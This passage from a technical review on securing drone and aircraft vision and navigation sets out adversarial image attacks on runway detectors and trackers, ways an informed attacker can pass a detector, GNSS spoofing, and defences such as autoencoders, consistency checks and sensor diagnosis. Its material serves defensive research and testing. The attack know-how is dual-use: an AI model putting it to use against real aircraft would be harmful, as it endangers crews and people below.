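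Random noise of the same size typically moves *s* by about 0.01, a hundred times less than the coordinated changes, because most of the random changes cancel out. This is why a network that works well with a grainy camera may still fail under attack. The ratio between the two effects grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so for a similar score on a 6.5-megapixel image it would be about 2,500.

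A neural network isn't linear, but it often behaves almost linearly for very small changes to an image, and the same thing happens.

### Who could alter the image

A digital attacker changes the pixel values after the camera has captured the image, which requires access to the camera's software, the flight computer or the connection between them. A physical attacker can only put an object, a marking or a light where the camera will capture it. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) reviews 237 papers covering both kinds of attack. Its examples of physical attacks include stickers on traffic signs and printed patches.

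For most aircraft, the physical attack is more plausible because it doesn't require access to the aircraft. An attacker who already controls the flight computer has simpler options, such as replacing the whole image or changing the commands to the motors. The digital attack still matters if the attacker has compromised only the camera, for example through its supplier, and wants to avoid notice.

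Distance limits what a physical attacker can do. A camera 2,448 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view covers about 1.3 metres of ground per pixel at a distance of 3 km, so a one-metre printed pattern beside the runway would fill less than one pixel. From 50 metres above a landing site, the same pattern would be about 47 pixels wide, which could be enough to affect a network. A delivery drone descending into a garden is therefore much more exposed to printed patterns than an airliner approaching a fenced airport. However, a beam of light aimed at the lens can spread across much of the image even from far away.

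Most experiments use digital changes because researchers can apply them to thousands of stored images. The results show how fragile a network is, but they probably overstate what someone on the ground could achieve.

### Effects on runway detection, obstacle avoidance and tracking

Much of the research on runways uses the Landing Approach Runway Detection dataset (LARD), released in 2023. It consists mostly of synthetic images from standard approach paths, with a small number of frames from real landings. *LARD 2.0* (2026) extends it to five data sources and adds a band of positions just outside the normal approach.

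In *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024) tried to make a network resistant to attack by training it on pairs of clean and altered images. The network had first learned from 35,000 images of road lanes, which look somewhat like runways. Five simulated organisations then each trained it on 2,800 LARD images and shared what their models had learned without sharing the images.

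On clean images, the average error was 19.5% for synthetic scenes and 26.3% for real ones, and the latter is already large for a landing aid. Under seven kinds of digital attack, the error rose only slightly, to 21.4% and 29.0%, but the network had trained on the same kinds of attack it was tested on, and there were only 103 real images. The error is also an average over six quantities, including the distance to the runway and the aircraft's roll, so it can't be used to tell how far from the runway the aircraft would end up.

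Ordinary changes in the view can do more damage than these attacks. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) studied a system in which a network finds the four corners of the runway and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position. The system's median position error was about 200 metres with unaltered images. Theau and Ducoffe then took 100 LARD images and searched for the worst combination of camera roll (up to 10 degrees either way) and a moderate change in contrast. The median error rose above 1,000 metres.

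The median mixes lost runways with wrong positions, because Theau and Ducoffe counted the error as 5,000 metres when the network lost the runway altogether. Losing the runway is the safer failure, because the software can detect that it has no position and abandon the approach. An aircraft also measures its own roll, so the software could rotate the image back before giving it to the network. But the system was most sensitive close to the runway, where the aircraft has least time to recover. Within 2.6 km, searching roll angles up to about 15 degrees was enough to find a failure in 90% of images, while at longer range the search had to extend to about 30 degrees.

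*DoubleStar* (Ce Zhou and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated an attack on the obstacle avoidance of a commercial drone in flight. Light projected at the drone's stereo cameras caused it to measure obstacles that did not exist, and it stopped suddenly or drifted away. A laser scanner might have exposed the false obstacles, because it measures distance with its own light instead of comparing two images.

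Manipulated images can also make a drone lose a target it is tracking. In *A Pluggable Solution For Robust UAV Tracking Against Attacks*, Jia, Li and colleagues tested software that follows a chosen person or vehicle through drone video. On three sets of recordings, one widely used tracker normally placed the target within 20 pixels of its true position in about 80% of frames. Four digital attacks reduced this to between 31% and 58%, depending on the attack and the recordings. In two live drone tests, one following a runner and the other a scooter rider, the tracker lost the target completely under attack. A tracking failure may only ruin a filming job, but it is a safety problem if the drone uses the tracker to keep its distance from people.

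### Rebuilding a clean image

One defence is to try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the network, often with a neural network called an *autoencoder*. Its first half, the encoder, compresses the image into a much smaller set of numbers, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the image from them. The compressed version keeps the main shapes but not every detail, so a faint, finely tuned pattern tends to disappear. The software can also compare the rebuilt image with the original and raise an alarm if they differ too much.

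TAS-S, the security project behind the visual-inertial spoofing detector, developed a version that trains in two stages. An autoencoder first learns to compress and rebuild clean images. The researchers then freeze it and train a second autoencoder to compress attacked images into the same kind of code. The final system combines the second encoder with the first decoder, which should turn an attacked image into something close to a clean one. The clean and attacked training images don't have to show the same scenes, which makes training data easier to collect.

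TAS-S had a reported average recovery ratio of 72.3% on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of familiar objects. This average includes clean images, for which the ratio was 87.9%. For the seven attacks alone, the ratio averaged about 70% and ranged from 61.5% to 80.0%. TAS-S improved only slightly on the best competing method, which averaged 71.0% with clean images included.

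It is unclear whether this system learned from any runway images. TAS-S describes training the clean autoencoder on a public runway dataset, but its experimental settings list COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The attacked training images came from another general collection. The test images were not of runways, so the 72.3% doesn't measure how well the method would work during a landing.

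There is stronger evidence for the defence that Jia and colleagues built for drone tracking. They trained a similar network to rebuild each frame so that it looks like the clean original and produces the same internal features and final output in the tracker. On average, the rebuilt frames restored the tracker's precision to 95.8% of its normal level, with little loss on clean video.

The defence slowed processing from 40 frames a second to 12 on the drone's computer. At 12 frames a second, a scooter moving at 5 metres a second travels about 40 cm between frames instead of 12 cm. That may be acceptable for following a scooter, but it leaves less time to avoid an obstacle. Compression can also remove real detail, such as a power line or the far end of a runway, so engineers need to test the defence on clean images of small and distant objects as carefully as on attacked images.

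### UNICAD

Rebuilding every image wastes computation when most are clean. *UNICAD* (Lopez Pellicer, Giatgong and colleagues, 2024), also from Lancaster University, describes a five-step process that rebuilds only the images that look unusual and then tries to identify the cause.

1. A network converts the image into a list of features. The better of the two versions uses DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, which gives 1,536 numbers per image.
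2. The software compares these features with stored *prototypes*, which are typical training examples of each class. About 0.17% of the training images serve as prototypes.
3. If the image is similar enough to its nearest prototype, UNICAD gives it that prototype's class and stops. Otherwise it treats the image as a possible attack or an example of a new class.
4. An autoencoder removes noise from the suspicious image.
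5. UNICAD compares the cleaned image with the prototypes again. If it now matches a known class, the software assigns that class and flags the original as an attack. If it still doesn't match, the software treats it as a new class and stores a new prototype.

The threshold in steps 3 and 5 depends on how similar images normally are to their prototypes. Suppose the average similarity is 0.80, the typical variation is 0.05, and the designer sets the threshold three times that variation below the average, at 0.65. An image with a similarity of 0.58 goes to the autoencoder. If cleaning raises the similarity to 0.77, UNICAD reports an attack. If it stays near 0.58, UNICAD reports a new class.

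This design is easier to interpret than an alarm alone, because an engineer can look at the prototype that the software matched. Its weakness is that it assumes any image the autoencoder can't clean belongs to a new class. Fog, a dirty lens or an attack that survives cleaning could therefore become a new prototype. An attacker might then teach the system to accept a manipulated image as a normal example of a class. On an aircraft, it would be safer to save the suspicious image and let an engineer decide after landing whether it shows a new class.

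The tests used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. UNICAD with DINOv2 classified 92.93% of clean images correctly, compared with 97.63% for DINOv2 without the defence. One of the three kinds of attack tested, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), builds up a perturbation over many small steps. Under PGD at ε = 0.01, UNICAD classified 77.77% of images correctly, compared with 56.8% without the defence. After training without trucks, it also recognised 83.38% of truck images as a new class. That test used only truck images, so it did not measure the false-alarm rate.

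These results show that one system can repair some attacked images and recognise some unfamiliar ones while losing less than five percentage points on clean images. They are weak evidence of how it would perform during landing, because CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide and each contains one large object. A runway several kilometres away is a small part of a much larger image, often seen through haze or glare. TAS-S lists tests on LARD as future work for UNICAD.

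Landing also differs from classification because the system has to measure position as well as choose the right label. A network can recognise a runway correctly but place its edges slightly wrong, and a test that only counts correct labels would not detect the error. With the camera described earlier, a runway 45 metres wide and 3 km away is about 35 pixels across. If an attack moves each edge outwards by one pixel, a system that estimates distance from width alone will underestimate the distance by about 160 metres.

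### Checks over time and against scene geometry

Software on an aircraft can test whether the camera's output is physically possible, using information that a collection of separate photographs lacks. It has a rough estimate of the aircraft's motion, and it may have a database with the exact size and position of the runway.

An aircraft can test a camera image by checking whether the four corners of the runway match a possible view of the real runway. The corners supply eight numbers, two each, and the camera's position and orientation have six unknowns. The two extra numbers provide a check, much as a fifth satellite lets a GNSS receiver test the other four. If an attack moves only one corner, the four will usually no longer match any possible view. If the inertial sensors supply the aircraft's orientation, only the three unknowns of position remain, which leaves five numbers for checking.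 An attacker can still pass the test by moving all four corners together to match the view from another plausible position.

The aircraft can also check whether the image changes as its motion predicts. Suppose it is 3 km from the runway and flying towards it at 70 metres a second. After ten seconds it should be 2.3 km away, and the runway should look about 30% wider. If the width in the image hasn't grown, either the image or the motion estimate is wrong. A position calculated from the image can also go through the same innovation and cumulative-sum tests as a GNSS position. Many image attacks affect each frame separately, so the calculated position may jump in ways no aircraft could move. As with GNSS, though, a slowly growing error can stay below the threshold.

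A physical object can pass the motion test more easily than a digital perturbation can. Because a false marking painted on the ground is a physical object, it grows and moves through the image as a real marking would. To detect it, the software needs another source of information, such as a runway database or a laser scanner. A database check also needs a trustworthy estimate of the aircraft's position. If that estimate comes from a spoofed GNSS receiver, the software may reject a genuine image of the runway.

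Most of the published evidence for such checks concerns cars. In *That Person Moves Like a Car*, Yanmao Man and colleagues (2023) compared each detected object's path with the normal motion of its class, so a "person" moving like a car raises an alarm. For landing aircraft, Theau and Ducoffe list consistency across video frames as future work. The geometry makes these checks promising, but engineers still need false-alarm rates from real flights with turbulence, cloud shadows and partly hidden runways.

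### Attackers who know about the defence

A detector that works well against known attacks may fail against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker can look for an image that fools the main network and also passes the detector, which is often possible because there are thousands of pixels to change.

A detector may weaken an attack only slightly, as the linear example shows. Suppose a detector calculates a second score, also with weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and raises an alarm if that score rises by more than 0.1. Its weights have the same sign as the main program's at 6,000 pixels and the opposite sign at 4,000. The original attack raises the detector's score by 0.2, which sets off the alarm. But an attacker who knows the detector's weights can leave 2,000 of the matching pixels unchanged. The detector's score then does not change, while the main score still rises by 0.8 instead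 of 1. The site that scored −0.6 now scores +0.2, so the program still reports it as clear.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated all ten of the detectors they examined by designing attacks that took each detector into account. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen newer defences, even though the developers had tried to test them against attackers who knew how they worked.

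The *UNICAD* paper reports no test against an attacker who knows the defence, and its results suggest that some of its attacks were too weak. Under PGD, accuracy was higher when the attack could change each pixel by up to ε = 0.3 (82.29%) than when the limit was ε = 0.01 (77.77%). Every change allowed at the smaller limit is also allowed at the larger one, so the best possible attack at 0.3 would reduce UNICAD's accuracy to 77.77% or lower, possibly much lower. The accuracy of one undefended network in the same tests also rose with the larger limit, from 0.05% to 32.12%, so the problem lies at least partly in the attack.

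Jia and colleagues provide a better test of unfamiliar attacks. They trained their defence on three of the four attacks, and against the fourth it still restored the main tracker's precision to 95–98% of normal. A competing defence recovered fully from the fourth attack, but against one that targeted the tracker's internal features it restored precision to only 62–70% of normal, barely above the 61–67% without any defence. However, the paper reports no attacks designed to defeat a particular defence, which are harder to resist than unfamiliar ones.

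An adequate test gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence and lets them target the whole system, including the autoencoder, the detector and any checks over time. It also uses several search methods to find the worst image. Theau and Ducoffe found that a standard search, which follows the direction of steepest increase in error, did worse than trying angles and contrasts at random. The standard search reached a median error of about 500 metres, while a more systematic search over the same range exceeded 1,000. A team that used only the standard search would have underestimated the worst-case error by about half.

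Testers can catch a broken attack by increasing ε, the limit on how much the attack can change each pixel. At 0.5, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing. If accuracy stays high, the test is flawed.

The test must also resemble the flight, with physical objects in the scene and video from airports and weather that the network did not train on. It should measure the false-alarm rate on clean footage, with the defence running at full speed on the aircraft's own computer. The camera's output should steer a simulated aircraft, as researchers have done with TaxiNet, a network for keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centreline, because an error that looks small in one frame can build up over an approach. A review by Lopez Pellicer and colleagues proposes scoring defences on speed, adaptability to new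 threats, interpretability and resource use. These criteria are sensible, but a high score on them can't replace a test against an informed attacker.

### Proofs of robustness

*Formal verification* uses a mathematical proof, so testers don't have to choose which attacks to try. It calculates the range of values each pixel could take under a specified disturbance and traces those ranges through the network. If the output stays the same throughout, this proves that no disturbance within those ranges can change it, whatever the attacker knows.

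The usual bound on pixel changes, ε, suits formal verification poorly when the camera moves. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a camera turning through 10 degrees in front of a traffic sign, during which one pixel goes from black to white and then to grey. An ε large enough to include that change would also include almost any other image, so no useful network could pass verification.

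Their method instead uses the geometry of a flat surface to calculate which pixel values a given camera movement can produce. This gives much tighter ranges and suits runways, which are nearly flat. The researchers applied it to a network that decides whether a runway is visible and found the network vulnerable to camera motion. However, the network used LARD images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. In an image that small, with a 60-degree field of view, a 45-metre-wide runway 3 km away would be only about half a pixel wide. A proof at this resolution is a useful first step, but a landing system needs much more detail, and the calculations become harder as the image and the network grow.

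Theau and Ducoffe's search could leave a formal verifier with less to check. It divides the range of angles and contrasts into boxes and rules out those that can't contain the worst case, provided the error changes smoothly. Within ten rounds it had ruled out more than 80% of the range. But the error jumps when the network loses the runway or switches to a different object, so the guarantee doesn't apply at some of the most dangerous moments for the aircraft.

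Statistical guarantees are easier to obtain than formal proofs but weaker. *LARD 2.0* describes work by Zouzou and colleagues, who add such guarantees to runway detectors using a method called conformal prediction. The method uses the detector's past errors to widen the box around a runway until the box should contain the whole runway at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. The rate holds only if new images resemble the ones used to set it, and an attacker can choose an image that doesn't. Formal proofs cover only the disturbances that the engineer has specified, so a network with a proof for every camera angle up to 10 degrees could still fail because of a printed pattern beside the landing site.

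## Deciding whether it is an attack and which sensor to distrust

An alarm from any of these detectors may be false, and even a correct alarm may not show which sensor is at fault. The chance that an alarm is correct depends on both the detector and how common attacks are where the aircraft is flying.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of unaffected flights. If one flight in 1,000 is attacked, 100,000 flights include 100 attacks. The detector raises an alarm on 99 of those flights, but also on 999 of the other 99,900. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are correct.

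Near the Baltic, where more than 27% of flights met interference in April 2025 according to Cozzens (2025), in *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*, the same detector would raise 26,730 correct alarms and 730 false ones, so about 97% would be correct. In general:

P(attack | alarm) = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the proportion of flights under attack.

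The Baltic figure counts jamming and spoofing together. Jamming is easy to recognise, so the relevant rate for a spoofing detector is the rate of spoofing alone, which is much less certain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reported about 6,000 spoofing incidents for 2025, but the true number may be 50 times higher, according to an Aviation Week article summarised in RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026).

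An aircraft could load a local estimate of GPS interference before take-off. EASA publishes a ranking of affected airspace, based mainly on the share of aircraft that broadcast low estimates of their own position accuracy. On 25 November 2026, the airspace around Ankara topped the 30-day list. None of the 49 regions listed was Dutch or British, although the period included the North Sea outage of 9 November. A low ranking is therefore a reason to require more evidence of an attack, but not a reason to ignore an alarm.

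A second, independent check can supply that evidence. Suppose it catches 90% of attacks and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If one flight in 1,000 is under attack and both checks raise an alarm, the second alarm increases the chance of a real attack from 9% to about 64%. The increase is smaller if one cause, such as a bad inertial sensor, can trigger both alarms.

How sure the software needs to be depends on the cost of a mistake. It should act when the chance of an attack exceeds

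*F* / (*F* + *M*)

where *F* is the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* is the cost of failing to act during an attack. Say that following a false position would cost 50 units, and that ignoring GNSS for a minute without need would cost 1. The threshold is then 2%, so the aircraft should stop using GNSS even if the alarm has only a 9% chance of being correct. If an unnecessary emergency landing costs 20 units, the threshold for landing is 29%. The same alarm would justify a landing near the Baltic but not in quiet airspace. These costs are invented, and real ones change during a flight, since a minute without GNSS matters more on approach than in cruise.

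### False terrain warnings

Airline crews already face this decision when spoofing sets off terrain warnings. The forward-looking function of a *terrain awareness and warning system* (TAWS) projects the flight path from the aircraft's position, usually supplied by GPS, and compares it with a database of ground heights. If the ground is too close, a voice calls "Pull up!" and the crew have to climb immediately. A spoofed position can make the system locate the aircraft over mountains that are really hundreds of kilometres away, and a spoofed altitude can make it calculate that the aircraft is too low.

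EASA's safety bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) reports that some crews have responded to false terrain warnings with steep climbs that they had not coordinated with air traffic control. Such a climb can take the aircraft through the path of another. The bulletin adds that terrain warnings take priority over traffic alerts, so the crew may not get a warning about the other aircraft when they need it. In a presentation to ICAO (2026), the UN's civil aviation agency, a European task force ranked these false climb commands as the most severe threat that spoofing creates in the cockpit.

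Pilots who hear false warnings every week become less likely to obey them. Ron Hay, who leads the international federation of airline pilots' associations, says in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* that the warnings are becoming normalised. Another pilot said that crews sometimes have to use the terrain inhibit switch to silence them, but according to slides from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, crews can't mute the warnings or turn them down. The two accounts probably concern different controls. On many airliners the switch disables the forward-looking function, while the older warnings that use a radio altimeter stay active and have no volume control.

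In cruise, a crew can often be certain that a terrain warning is false, because an aircraft whose barometric altimeter reads 35,000 feet is well above the highest ground on Earth, at about 29,000 feet. But about a quarter of the spoofing incidents in EASA's 2025 figure happened during approach, when the ground is close. A crew who have learned to dismiss false warnings over the Black Sea may dismiss a real one on approach a few hours later.

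EASA revised its bulletin on 3 July 2026. The recommendations are not mandatory, and no cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing, so crews have to look for indirect signs. EASA recommends that they:

- compare the aircraft's position with ground-based navigation aids, and watch the navigation system's own estimate of its uncertainty;
- compare GNSS time with another clock;
- listen closely to air traffic control near a spoofing area;
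- follow the manufacturer's instructions for that type of aircraft, and report what happened.

EASA's website also lists an abnormal difference between ground speed and true airspeed as a symptom. If an airliner has a true airspeed of 450 knots and GNSS gives a ground speed of 150 knots, the headwind would have to be 300 knots, which is stronger than almost any jet stream.

The bulletin introduces a radio call, "GNSS PULL UP", for crews climbing in response to a terrain warning that interference may have caused. The controller can then warn other aircraft nearby. The bulletin does not tell crews to switch off the terrain warning. This is a sensible compromise on approach, because the crew can climb without first working out whether the warning is real. EASA's *GNSS Interference in Rotorcraft Operations* (2026) similarly encourages helicopter pilots to treat every integrity warning as real.

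Autonomous aircraft could use a more precise version of the cruise check. The software would estimate the aircraft's position from sources other than GNSS, draw a circle as wide as the uncertainty in that position, and find the highest ground inside it or along the path ahead. If the barometric altitude clears that ground by a margin that allows for variations in air pressure, the warning is false. Otherwise the aircraft should climb.

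### Which of three sensors is wrong

Once an alarm is probably real, the software has to work out which sensor is unreliable. For example, a descending drone might have GPS, a barometer and a camera system that measures motion, each of which gives the change in height over the past 20 seconds. Readings from healthy sensors rarely differ by more than 6 metres, so the software treats a larger difference as a disagreement.

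| GPS | Camera | Barometer | Pairs that disagree | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 m | −30 m | −31 m | GPS–camera, GPS–barometer | GPS is wrong |
| −30 m | −12 m | −31 m | GPS–camera, camera–barometer | The camera is wrong |
| −30 m | −29 m | −14 m | GPS–barometer, camera–barometer | The barometer is wrong |
| −20 m | −30 m | −25 m | GPS–camera | GPS or the camera is wrong |
| −10 m | −20 m | −30 m | All three | At least two are wrong |

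When one sensor disagrees with two others that agree, it is almost certainly the one that is wrong. Otherwise, the other two would both have to be wrong by nearly the same amount. If each sensor fails independently on one flight in 1,000, a double failure is about a thousand times rarer than a single one, and most double failures would not produce matching errors.

When only GPS and the camera disagree, with the barometer halfway between them, either one could be wrong, and waiting longer may show which. If GPS is drifting and the other errors are steady, the measured changes in height after 40 seconds might be −40 metres for GPS, −57 for the camera and −52 for the barometer, so that GPS now disagrees with both of the others. Waiting allows another 20 seconds of drift, so the drone should slow its descent in the meantime.

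If all three disagree, one may still be right, but these readings can't show which. Adding sensors helps only if most of them are reliable. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) has the same limit in its method for groups of drones that measure the distances between them. A spoofer that shifts every drone by the same amount leaves those distances unchanged, so the swarm needs outside position references, and the paper's method fails once half of those references are compromised.

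The barometer can't help with horizontal errors, which leaves only GPS and the camera. When they disagree, either could be wrong, so the drone needs a third source, such as a laser scanner, a radio beacon or a model of how it should move. An inertial sensor is an independent source only if the camera system doesn't already use its readings.

Knowing which sensor is wrong doesn't reveal the cause, but the history of its error can help distinguish natural drift from an attack. The method for swarms models drift as a smooth process and an attack as a ramp that begins at a particular moment, then fits both models to the recorded error. It needs about 10 seconds of data from before the attack to separate the two reliably.

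### DeLorean

Simple voting isn't always possible because sensors measure different things, such as rotation for a gyroscope and heading for a magnetometer. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) describes DeLorean, a system that traces abnormal motion back to the sensors responsible. It covers GPS, gyroscopes, accelerometers, barometers and magnetometers, but not cameras.

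DeLorean starts when a separate detector raises an alarm. It then calculates how much each quantity in the vehicle's estimated state, such as position, acceleration or angle, has changed between time steps. The researchers set each quantity's limit at the median change plus three standard deviations, using 15 to 25 flights without attacks. For one of their drones, the limit for position along one horizontal axis was 3.4 metres. DeLorean marks GPS as under attack if the position jumps by more than this in two consecutive pairs of time steps, such as by 6 metres and then 8 metres, but not if it does so only once.

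A *factor graph* connects these changes to the sensors by splitting one large probability calculation into small functions, each linking a change in one quantity to whether its sensor is reliable. The result is easy to interpret because an engineer can see which quantity exceeded its limit, by how much, and which sensor it depends on.

In simulation, Dash and colleagues attacked up to four of the five types of sensor at once. DeLorean correctly identified the attacked sensors in 95% of cases on average, compared with 56% to 62.5% for three methods that check each reading against a prediction. On three real drones and a ground rover, it averaged 92% to 98% in tests that included attacks on all five types.

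Knowing which sensor was wrong also helped keep drones on course. In one test with false GPS and accelerometer readings, a comparison method that distrusted every sensor sent a drone to 18 metres instead of 10. With DeLorean, a drone in a similar test stayed within 1.5 metres of its path.

The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. In 20 simulated flights with wind and no attack, DeLorean wrongly reported an attack in one, compared with three or four for the other methods. It apparently dismissed three of the detector's four false alarms and confirmed the fourth. If it confirms 95% of real attacks and 25% of false alarms, its confirmation would raise the chance that an alarm in quiet airspace is real from 9% to only just over 25%. DeLorean's calculation starts from a 50% chance that each sensor is under attack, which is far too high for quiet airspace.

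The attacks were also fairly easy to notice. Dash and colleagues added errors to the readings in software. The GPS errors ranged from 5 to 50 metres, while the position limits were mostly between 3 and 6 metres. A position that drifts by 20 centimetres per step would stay far below those limits. Some of DeLorean's advantage may come from requiring two abnormal changes, while the competing methods looked only at the latest step. A fairer comparison would apply the same rule to the competing methods.

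### Watching how a network reaches its decision

A neural network that steers a drone has no per-sensor limits that an engineer could look up, so Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much each input contributed to the network's decision and looked for sudden changes. Their simulated drone had a *learned policy*, a network trained by trial and error to turn observations into flight commands. The network took in five recent depth images and the direction and distance to the drone's goal, and output a forward speed and a rate of turn.

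The contributions were *Shapley values*, which come from game theory and divide a result among the players who produced it. An input's Shapley value is the change in the output when that input is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added.

Suppose a policy sets an aircraft's turn rate from two inputs, a depth image and the direction to the goal, and outputs zero when it has neither. Given only the image, it turns right at 20 degrees per second to avoid a column. Given only the direction, it turns left at 8, and given both, it turns right at 16. Counting right turns as positive, adding the image first changes the output by +20, and adding it second changes the output from −8 to +16, or by +24. The image's Shapley value is the average of these changes, +22. The same calculation gives −6 for the direction, and the two values add up to the command of +16. If the image's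 contribution fell to −11 while the column was still ahead, that would be a reason to suspect an attack on the image.

The attack altered the depth images in many small steps, using full knowledge of the policy. The drone's success rate on an obstacle course fell from 97% to 35%. Part of that drop occurred because the researchers also switched off a safety aid that pushed the drone away from obstacles. Without the aid, the drone completed the course 80% of the time when it was not under attack.

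Hickling and colleagues tried two main detectors. The first turned the Shapley values for every pixel into an image and used a network to classify it. It was 80% accurate, but calculating the values took 13 to 21 seconds per step, about as long as the drone needed to fly the course. The second calculated only 48 values, at a layer inside the policy, and tracked them over ten steps with a network designed for sequences. It reached 90% to 91% accuracy in about 0.02 seconds.

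That speed is practical, but the accuracy isn't high enough for flight. The tests used equal numbers of clean and attacked states, unlike a normal flight. If 10% of clean states produce a false alarm and the drone makes 13 decisions a second, it will get more than one false alarm a second. The system's only response to an alarm is to stop the drone, so the drone would hardly move, and a fixed-wing aircraft couldn't use this response because it can't stop in flight.

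Only about 61% of the attacks changed the command by a large amount, and the detector may be better at catching those than the harmless ones. But the attacks targeted only the policy, and an attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool both.

It is also unclear how much the Shapley values helped. The paper doesn't test the same sequence detector on the 48 raw values from that layer. If the raw values worked equally well, the system could skip computing the Shapley values.

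### When an explanation is no better than a plain check

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2018), Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues made tiny changes to images that left a neural network's answer the same but changed which regions the explanation of that answer marked as important. A detector that uses explanations to spot attacks could raise a false alarm over such a change, and an engineer could look for the fault in the wrong part of the image.

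An attacker may also be able to change the decision while keeping the explanation looking normal, which is more dangerous. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee against this for models that combine many predictions, each made from a small random subset of the input. If the attacker can alter only a limited number of input features, at least some of them must appear among the features the explanation ranks as most important. The guarantee might cover a small printed patch, but not an attack that changes every pixel slightly.

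An explanation may also misdescribe how the network works. The Shapley values in the drone study are approximations, because calculating them exactly would require far too many combinations of inputs. Hickling and colleagues checked that the values added up to the actual command, apart from a small constant difference. This test is useful but not sufficient, because in the two-input example, contributions of +10 and +6 would also add up to +16 but give a completely wrong account of the decision. Someone who controls the model can also make explanations misleading on purpose. *SHLIME* (2025) builds on work by Dylan Slack and colleagues, who made a biased classifier look harmless by having it behave differently on the artificial inputs that explanation tools use.

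For a false GPS position, a consistency check is often as good as any of these methods and much easier to test. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, divides each innovation by the largest value it allows. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) describes how PX4 rejects a reading if this ratio exceeds 1 and treats a long run of rejections as a sign of spoofing or a faulty sensor. The ratio itself explains the rejection, because it shows which sensor disagrees with the prediction and by how much.

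Plain checks work best when the error is sudden and at least two independent sources measure the same quantity. Slow drift can escape them. Explanations of a network's decisions are also slow to reveal GPS drift, because each decision looks normal for the position the network receives. Explanations are most useful when nothing else on board can check the output, as when a network judges a landing site from one camera. Even then, they are more useful to an engineer studying the images after the flight than to software that must react within a second.

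### What a remote pilot needs to see

If two explanations remain, the software may ask a person on the ground to decide. Most of the evidence on how people cope with this uncertainty comes from airline cockpits. Franklin (2026) writes in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, an article for EASA, that crews may not know at first whether the problem is interference, a malfunction or something affecting the whole area. Under stress, they may also concentrate on the technical fault and lose track of the wider situation. The task is harder still for remote pilots, because they can't look out of a window or feel the aircraft turn.

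The pilot needs to know where the aircraft is, how large the error could be and how quickly it is growing. A label such as "GPS attack, 91%" would not help much because it leaves these out. The display should show which sensors disagree, by how much and since when, along with every explanation that still fits. It should also show what the software has already changed and how long the pilot has to decide. For example, it could show that the GPS position moved 180 metres east in one minute while the positions from the camera and a radio beacon stayed within 10 metres of each other, that the aircraft has stopped using GPS, and that it can hold safely for four minutes.

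A map that uses the spoofed position is particularly dangerous because it will show the aircraft on course, and the pilot may then overrule software that is right. The map should therefore show the GPS position and the independent estimate as separate symbols. Video from the aircraft can help the pilot choose between them, unless the camera is also suspect.

If a pilot takes 15 seconds to read and understand the display, an aircraft flying at 20 metres a second travels 300 metres in that time, and the radio link may fail before the pilot's response arrives. Meanwhile, the software has to keep the aircraft safe without help, for example by climbing or circling over open ground. The effects of spoofing can outlast the exposure, so the warning should stay on after the aircraft leaves the affected area, and the pilot shouldn't trust GPS again until it has agreed with an independent source for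 several minutes.

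## Navigating without the distrusted sensor

Once the software identifies an unreliable sensor, the mildest response is to stop using it and estimate the aircraft's position from other sources. The position estimate changes, but the controller keeps the settings that engineers tested before the flight. If the alarm was false, the software can start using the sensor again. Changing the controller's settings is riskier, because the wrong settings can crash an aircraft even with working sensors.

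A Kalman filter can reduce a sensor's influence without dropping it. The drone in the earlier example had a gain of 0.8, so a false 200-metre jump in its GNSS position would move its estimate by 160 metres. If the software assigns GNSS a typical error of 50 metres instead of 5, the gain falls to about 0.04, and the same jump moves the estimate by less than 8 metres. However, the receiver keeps reporting the false position, and at that gain about 18 readings would pull the estimate halfway to it. This takes less than two seconds at ten readings a second. The filter should therefore exclude GNSS once an attack is likely.

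After the software excludes GNSS, its position estimate still contains any error it absorbed during the attack. A slow spoofing attack may also have corrupted the velocity estimate, and an error of 1 metre per second adds 60 metres of position error every minute. To correct this, the software can store its recent estimates, return to one from before the attack, and recalculate the position using the inertial readings since then. This works only if it still has an estimate from before the attack began.

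### How long inertial navigation lasts

Inertial sensors can take over immediately because they are already running. The software adds up the accelerometer's readings once to get velocity and again to get position, so a constant error *b* in the accelerometer produces

position error = ½ *b* *t*²

An accelerometer bias of 1 milli-g, a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, causes a position error of about 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 km after ten minutes.

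A gyroscope error grows even faster. The software has to separate gravity from the aircraft's own acceleration, so it needs to know which way is down. A constant gyroscope error *w* tilts that direction by an angle *wt*, and part of gravity, about *gwt*, then looks like sideways acceleration. Adding this up twice gives

position error = ⅙ *g* *w* *t*³

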